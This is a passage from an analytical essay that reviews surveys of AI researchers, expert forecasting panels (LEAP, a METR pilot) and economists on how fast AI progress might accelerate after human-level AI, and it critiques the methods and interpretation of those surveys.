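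The same figures give a rough idea of how long takeoff would most likely last, which AI Impacts didn't ask. The imagined respondent's chance of vastly better AI reaches 50% about 17 years after HLMI if their uncertainty is about a barrier, or about 22 years if the yearly chance drops to 3% after the second year. For comparison, *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast has a median of about 13 months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

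Those milestones differ from the survey's, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman at research first, so by the time machines could do the last manual job, they would already be far better than people at intellectual work. A researcher who believed the scenario should therefore have given a high chance of vastly better AI within two years of HLMI, perhaps with some doubt about the manual professions, but most researchers gave a low one.

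The imagined respondent is not necessarily a typical researcher, however, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three people answer. One gives 5% for two years and 95% for thirty, another gives 10% and 20%, and the last gives 40% and 60%. The medians are 10% and 60%, as in the survey, but nobody gave both. The first person expects the yearly chance to rise steeply, and the other two expect it to fall.

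The medians show that at least some respondents expect the yearly chance to change over time. If every respondent assumed a constant yearly chance, whoever gave the median answer for two years would also give the median answer for thirty, and the medians would be 10% and 79%. Finding out how many respondents expect a change, and in which direction, would require comparing each person's two answers.

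### Seven years of almost identical answers

The answers about takeoff barely changed between 2016 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved a long way.

| Median answer or forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technology within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
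| Dramatically faster technology within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Feedback-loop argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year from 2016 to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. None of the five takeoff medians changed over those fourteen months.

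One explanation is that researchers treat when HLMI will arrive and how fast progress will be afterwards as separate questions, which they logically are. Chatbots that arrive earlier than expected are a reason to bring forward the date of HLMI, but they are little evidence of how fast progress will be after that. If researchers doubted a fast takeoff just because they generally underestimate AI, the surprise of 2023 should probably have weakened those doubts too.

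But the answers may also have stayed the same because few respondents had thought about the question. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who has never considered how long takeoff might last could well choose 10% to mean "unlikely" and 80% to mean "likely", whatever has happened in AI that year. Also, if many people answer exactly 10%, a fair number of the others can change their minds without affecting the median. These stable answers are therefore only weak evidence that researchers hold a settled view.

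### Two dates for nearly the same event

The last two rows of the table raise a more serious doubt about the surveys. AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

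The gap is just as clear in respondents' raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data. Among people asked about the next twenty years, the median answers were a 30% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by then, but only a 2% chance that they would be able to do all occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had first estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff,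 although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

This affects the takeoff answers because they all start from HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the median takeoff answers would imply a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions by 2077. That is almost four decades before the date by which the other group gave even odds that machines could do every job. AI Impacts has not asked how fast things would move after full automation of labour, and the answers to that question might have been quite different.

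The answers about jobs also suggest why many researchers doubt the feedback loop. In the models, AI research is one of the first kinds of work to be automated, and everything else follows from that. The researchers surveyed seem to expect it to be among the last. In 2016, the median date for machines being able to do the job of an AI researcher, meaning the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance, was 80 years away for those who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia, and 124 for North America. The corresponding date for HLMI, when machines can do every task in that job and in all others, was only 45 years away. In 2023, when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematics was the most common category, ahead of science and healthcare. Forecasts for the job of AI researcher have moved earlier since 2016. But someone who still expects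 it to be among the last jobs automated would expect the loop to start late, when there is little other work left to automate.

People who quote these surveys usually leave out the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date, 2047, had been reported far more widely than the later one. His own summary pools the two questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, although he is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

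Question format may also have affected the takeoff answers directly. Every question with a time limit gave a fixed period and asked for a probability. When AI Impacts tried both formats on timelines, fixed-period questions produced later forecasts than questions asking for a date.

### Who answered

About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not respond. One commenter argued that researchers who see little risk in AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. It says about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, too few to move a median far even if they were more eager than others to take part.

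These replies mainly concern answers about human extinction, but most also apply to takeoff. If sceptics are underrepresented, the surveys probably make the field look more favourable to a fast takeoff than it is. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the people most interested in general AI gave the highest chances of a fast takeoff. Adding the missing sceptics would widen the gap between researchers and the models.

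Other imbalances could work in the opposite direction. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and Field and colleagues later found that academics doubted explosive growth more than people at the leading AI companies did. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did, though it isn't clear that they also expect a faster takeoff. According to AI Impacts, senior researchers also responded less often, with those who had more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. In 2016, however, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

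A larger problem is that the answers are old. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and was still promising the results "soon" in its FAQ in October 2025. It had not posted them on its blog by January 2026, so the newest published answers on takeoff date from October 2023. The respondents had not seen the fast-takeoff models, which came out from 2025 onwards, and the feedback loop they were judging, in which AI speeds up AI research, hardly existed yet. The median answers on takeoff did not change after ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT was evidence about what AI could do, and only indirectly about how much it could speed up AI research.

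## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected newer forecasts than AI Impacts has published. Since June 2025, it has asked the same group of people questions about AI roughly once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most of the questions are about what AI will be able to do by a certain date. The institute asked about takeoff speed more directly in a small pilot study with METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems.

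### How LEAP works

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set out to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, starting with 339. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) breaks these down into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, two groups that AI Impacts does not survey.

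Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 candidates for the panel, but only 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey by the time of the report. Among candidates from industry, under 4% had. Reweighting the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists did not change the main conclusions. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers could observe, which did not include nonparticipants' views on AI.

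LEAP gives panelists more reason to think carefully than earlier surveys did. The institute ties their pay to their accuracy, using scoring rules from the same family as the Brier score. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Even so, the experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

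The disagreements had little to do with profession. In *Introducing LEAP*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. This is compatible with the split Field and colleagues found between academics and company researchers, because that split concerned what happens after AI can do AI research, while LEAP's early questions were mostly about benchmarks, investment and adoption. Also, only 20 of the people from industry worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to detect a difference unless it was large.

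### "Rapid progress" by 2030

In the first LEAP survey, panelists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a good literature review and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, and does years of research in days or weeks. The descriptions covered what AI could do at a reasonable cost, whether or not anyone was using it to do so. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario.

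*Introducing LEAP* contrasts these answers with public forecasts by the heads of AI companies.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and maybe than all people by 2027 or 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably before January 2029, when President Trump's second term ends |
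| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something close to AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

The institute summarised the company heads as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That fits Musk, Amodei and Altman, but Hassabis's range doesn't start until 2030. Most of the panel clearly expected slower progress than the first three did, but it is less clear how far the panel disagreed with Hassabis.

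Nearly all of these forecasts are timelines. Only Musk gave dates for two milestones, AI that surpasses any one person and AI that surpasses everyone, which imply a takeoff of about two or three years. Hassabis also said that AI might bring change ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. If that revolution took about a century, he was describing a decade, much longer than the takeoffs in the models.

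The scenario question is also a poor guide to what panelists think about takeoff, because a high probability of rapid progress by 2030 can reflect an early AGI date rather than a belief in fast takeoff. Ada, the hypothetical forecaster with a late AGI date and a short takeoff, would give rapid progress by 2030 a very low probability, while Ben, with an early date and a long takeoff, would give it a high one.

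### The dispute over the 23%

The institute asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. In its November 2025 report, it described the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it had not asked how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the difference to an election, in which a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

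A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked through how far the two numbers could diverge. Take an expert with beliefs like those in titotal's example, who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, 20% will choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share of the panel that the expert should expect to choose it is:

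0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP penalises the square of each error, so 36% would also give this expert the best expected score. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

By the same calculation, an expert with this view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert who trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct would be giving it a 23% chance. One who expected 70% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happened, and nobody to report it if it didn't, would be giving it a 33% chance. Nobody knows which of these describes the typical panelist. Many probably ignored the wording and gave the chance of the scenario itself, as one superforecaster later said he had done. The average of 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions.

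The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel would settle the matter well enough to score forecasts and pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the problem had no large effect on the findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair to the report as a whole, but few of its questions dealt with AI progress in general, and this was the one most likely to be quoted. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal suggested that future surveys ask panelists for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote, although the institute could score only the forecast.

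Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that load dishwashers and AI songs as good as a major record label's, and panelists who expected less than that had no lower option. This might push answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could choose the slow scenario as the best match for anything slower, and that some of them thought AI had already reached it. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios mattered would require asking the question again with different ones.

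### The AGI date in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI by name. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists.

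The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057.

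That date is cautious compared with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. LEAP's experts gave a later date for an easier milestone (HLMI also includes physical work), after two and a half more years of fast progress. The different mix of professions may explain part of this, and so may the need for a majority of the panel to agree, which could take a while after the first such system appears. LEAP's definition also refers to occupations, and AI Impacts got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks.

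These results don't show how long takeoff lasts. The same survey asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary contains no figures for that question. Even with those figures, the time between the forecast dates for AGI and the rapid scenario would cover the beginning of a takeoff at most, because the scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best people, which is close to the institute's definition of AGI.

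Panelists have slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025. The institute asks them where AI will rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. In 2026, experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

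AI's impact in 2040 depends on when powerful AI arrives, how widely people use it, and how fast it improves. Someone who expected a six-month takeoff in 2041 might therefore choose a lower level (8) than someone who expected steady progress from now on (9).

### A slowdown within the forecasts

Two questions in the spring 2026 survey do concern the pace of progress before AGI. They ask about METR's estimate of AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks, which was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030.

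The first forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months for the rest of 2026. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes just over one more doubling, but the second forecast implies that this will take three or four years. Together, the median answers imply that progress will slow to a quarter of its pace or less, starting in about eight months. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

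The two medians may come from different people, and one question asked for a length of time while the other asked for a year. Panelists may also have expected long tasks to be harder to complete reliably. Still, an expert who expected an accelerating feedback loop before 2030 is unlikely to have given both answers. Before the survey closed, METR cast doubt on the nearer forecast by measuring a horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

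### What panelists expect to follow rapid progress

In two later surveys, the institute asked panelists to assume that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, or that it had been rapid, and then to forecast what would follow. Panelists didn't have to predict how fast AI would progress, which avoids the problem with the 23% figure.

The tenth survey, from June and July 2026, covered economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. For developing economies, the forecast is close to 6%, about the same as their growth rate in the 2000s.

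At 5% annual growth, output doubles in 14 years, whereas even Paul Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires it to double in four. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050, and at 10% output doubles about every seven years. So the typical panelist does not expect an economic takeoff to be under way in 2050, even if machines match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Output could in principle have grown explosively and levelled off by then, but nothing in the institute's summary suggests that many panelists had this in mind.

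This is stronger evidence of doubt about fast takeoff than any of LEAP's dates for AGI, but it concerns only the economy. A panelist could expect AI to become vastly superhuman in 2031 and still think that laws, factories and habits would limit economic growth.

The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probabilities of such a catastrophe after rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. After slow progress, they are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written rationales that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But after rapid progress, about half of the century's risk comes after 2050, which would be odd if the experts thought a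 takeoff in the early 2030s would settle whether such a catastrophe happens.

### Looking for the feedback loop

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, to explore the idea that AI could cause explosive growth in its own abilities, but the questions it reported addressed this only indirectly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the largest data centres to draw 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million. The median expert also expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a new OpenAI model did so soon after the survey closed.

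These numbers could all rise without a feedback loop. Some panelists pointed out that a stock market bubble would raise the value of companies per employee. Companies would also build data centres for ordinary customers as well as for research. And a loop could begin without much change in hiring or valuations. Finding out whether experts expect a loop therefore requires asking them whether progress will speed up.

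### The METR pilot

METR and the institute asked that in a pilot published in August 2025. They recruited ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast.

To make this precise, they used effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it grew tenfold in each of those six years, or a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration would then mean another millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

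No single test suits two very different models, so it is hard to decide whether they perform equally well. Participants had to imagine a panel of experts judging how much economic value each model could provide.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought the acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training, and probably not from a faster build-up of physical computing power.

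METR then asked what participants would think if AI passed various tests of research ability.

- If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month, the median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%.
- If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group learned much, since many participants expected this to happen by 2027 anyway.
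- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR read the first of these results as a sign that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The superforecasters did move most of the way, but the experts hardly moved at all. The experts saw AI that beats people at a month's research as barely a reason to expect faster progress, but they saw AI that could replace researchers as a strong one. Their doubts seem to be about the parts of a researcher's work that a month-long project leaves out. Once AI can do those parts too, their answers come closer to the fast-takeoff models, although a threefold acceleration is still far short of the tenfold one that Chan and colleagues calculate.

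The deadline also lowered the forecasts. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. If AI passed the test only at the end of 2027, and progress until then had kept its usual pace, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028. Someone who expected AI research to go four times as fast from the start of 2028 could therefore answer "no", as could someone who expected automated research in 2030 and an explosion in 2031.

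The groups disagreed far more about the consequences for society. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%.

Assuming a threefold acceleration, or even a tenfold one, did not close this gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but tripling 0.5% gives only 1.5%, while tripling 18% gives 54%. Judging by their rationales, the groups disagreed both about what a threefold acceleration meant and about what would follow from it. Experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and thought that physical and technical barriers, and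 people's efforts to intervene, would prevent such sudden changes.

With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can move noticeably if one person changes their answer. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of thousands or more. The experts were also not typical of the field, since only one had a doctorate in computer science and all had some experience of forecasting AI trends, which may attract people who take an acceleration seriously. METR calls the results no more than suggestive. They are useful mainly for showing where opinions divide. The 20% could easily have been 10% or 40% with another eight people.

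### Which questions measure speed

The panels' questions fall into three groups once the dates are separated from the pace of progress.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Share of the panel that will choose rapid progress by 2030 | Date, and opinion of the panel |
| Year of AGI | Date |
| Impact of AI in 2040 | Date, speed and adoption |
| 80% time horizon in 2026 and year it reaches eight hours | Speed before AGI |
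| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | Date and speed |
| Threefold acceleration if AI can do certain kinds of research | Mostly speed, but with a short deadline |
| Economic growth in 2050 after rapid progress by 2030 | Economic speed |

LEAP's best-known results, the 23% and the year 2050, are about dates. Answers to the questions closest to takeoff speed suggest a slow takeoff, especially for the economy, but the only direct answers about an acceleration of AI research come from 18 people in 2025.

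LEAP could settle much of this by adding one question. Its panelists will already vote on whether AGI exists. The institute could also ask them how many years after a yes vote they expect AI to far surpass the best people at everything.

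## Economists' forecasts of growth

LEAP's median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, even after rapid AI progress by 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a group of experts, mostly economists, a similar question about the United States. The economists forecast even lower growth, and their written reasons were mainly about how economies absorb new technology.

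### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete on average. About 2.5% of those invited are in the final sample: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The sample also includes 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers tried to recruit very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two are in the sample. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to senior and North American ones. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4% to 3.5%. Their forecast with no assumption about AI stayed at 2.5%.

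Participants considered the same three scenarios as LEAP's panelists, each describing AI at the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, robots can also repair the plumbing in any home and do the most dexterous factory jobs. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and its computing costs no more than the professional's pay.

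Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice, which avoided the problem with LEAP's 23%. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. AI experts, who include both the company staff and the policy researchers, gave rapid progress 16%, and superforecasters gave it 13%.

### Growth and jobs after rapid progress

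Participants forecast average yearly growth for 2025–29 and for 2045–49. They did so first with no assumption about AI, then for each scenario.

| Median forecast of yearly growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–49, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
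| 80% range for 2045–49, rapid AI progress | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, though it is higher than most official forecasts. At 3.5%, output would double in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The American economy grew faster than 3.5% a year between 1951 and 1973.

AI experts' forecasts varied widely around their median. Assuming rapid AI progress, at least a quarter of the experts expected annual growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and at least a quarter expected 3.1% or less. Even 10% growth is slower than what Paul Christiano calls a "slow" takeoff.

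Forecasts for employment changed more. The labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing, and to 55% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the larger fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. But the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, which implies that most of the people who lost these jobs would stop looking for work.

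A boom could fall between the two periods that the growth questions covered. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, and the second period doesn't begin until 2045. Some participants had a temporary boom in mind. One economist, for example, expected AI to raise growth mainly while firms were adopting it, and growth to fall back once most industries had adopted it.

The economists' other answers, however, are hard to reconcile with a very large boom. Their median forecast, assuming rapid progress, was that the typical household's yearly income would rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 at constant prices, or 0.8% a year. The economy could grow many times over while typical incomes rose that slowly only if the rich took nearly all the gains. The economists expected the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71% to 80%, which is a large increase but far smaller than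 this would require.

A few participants accepted most of the premises of explosive growth but still forecast much slower growth. One superforecaster expected "super AGI" by 2035 and abundant fusion power by 2050, and wrote that growth would then "only be limited by the laws of physics". For the late 2040s, the same person forecast growth of 10.4% a year if AI progress was rapid, a figure they got by roughly doubling America's growth rate in the two decades after 1949. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

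### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about what it would do to the economy. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the economists' combined growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average.

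| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement between economists concerns what AI would do to the economy.

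Disagreement about the probability of rapid AI progress explains little of the variation in economists' growth forecasts, as a rough calculation shows. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 7% and 20%, and rapid progress added about one percentage point to their growth forecasts. Raising its probability from 7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts for 2025–29 still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

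The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even rapid AI progress would have a modest effect on growth. If they had expected it to raise growth to 30% a year, as it does in some models of explosive growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have made a difference of about 3.6 points. Cunningham's conclusion could still be right about a wider group that includes people who expect such high growth.

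The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Participants gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the analysis combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between 17% and 60%. Their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so separating the two would probably not reverse the result for 2025–29.

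The long-run result is less secure because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who agree that AI will match the best people by then could still disagree about whether it becomes vastly superhuman in 2031 or never, and the analysis would count this disagreement about takeoff as one about economics. At least one economist forecast high growth in all three scenarios because of a "substantial probability" of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different AI under the same label, but they think the effect was small because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in similar ways.

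### Output depends on the tasks that improve least

One argument for slow growth is that however capable AI becomes at most tasks, the remaining tasks will limit output. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses, beds and surgeons. Once diagnosis is cheap, making it cheaper hardly helps, because the hospital is still short of staff and beds.

Economists express this with a formula for total output, Y. In a simple version, the economy consists of n equally important tasks, and x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each that get done:

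Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) ÷ n]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and output has a ceiling as long as some tasks stay at a fixed level.

Suppose ρ is −1 and every task starts at 1, so output is also 1. Then AI makes half of all tasks free, and people can have as much of them as they like. Those tasks now add nothing to the sum, because 1 divided by an unlimited amount is zero. The other half still add 1 each, which gives:

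Y = n ÷ (n/2) = 2

Output only doubles, even though half of all work now costs nothing. If AI had increased the amount of that work only tenfold, output would have reached 1.82 times its original level, so going from ten times as much to an unlimited amount raises output by just a tenth. AI could therefore go from very good to vastly superhuman at half of all tasks with little effect on growth statistics.

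One LEAP panelist compared bottlenecks to a shipping canal. The narrowest lock limits the size of any ship that goes all the way through, so widening the other locks doesn't let a larger ship pass.

The doubling assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining half of the tasks, twice as many people work on each one, and output rises to four times its original level. Spread over 20 years, that is about 7% growth a year, much faster than the economists expect. Growth falls back once the automation is complete.

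The argument assumes that some essential tasks will remain beyond AI, either because it can't do them or because people won't let it. But if AI makes 90% of tasks free and everybody moves to the last 10%, the same formula gives a hundredfold increase in output, or 26% growth a year over 20 years. So a bottleneck alone doesn't rule out explosive growth for a decade or two. A sceptic also has to think that the remaining tasks are a large share of the economy, that the share will shrink slowly, or that displaced workers can't easily move into them.

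Some low estimates assume that AI's abilities will be limited. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. According to Karger and colleagues, his main reason is that most of the tasks AI now affects have little value or are still hard to automate reliably. His estimate is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could do almost everything.

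### Slow adoption

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms would adopt AI slowly, some much later than others. Many pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity only decades after they appeared. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a general theory on this kind of evidence. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP report. The essay distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Each step takes time, and the last depends on how fast institutions can change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

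Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came around forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and retrained their workers. By analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot may gain little until it reorganises their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

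Computers, a more recent precedent, arguably raised yearly growth in total factor productivity by about 0.65 percentage points in the late 1990s. The economists' overall forecasts imply that AI will have about half that effect by 2030 and a similar effect by 2050.

Official statistics may also understate AI's early benefits. A firm that adopts AI spends heavily on new procedures and training, which national accounts mostly don't record as investment. Its costs rise while its measured output stays flat, and the gains appear years later. Some economists in the survey expected this pattern.

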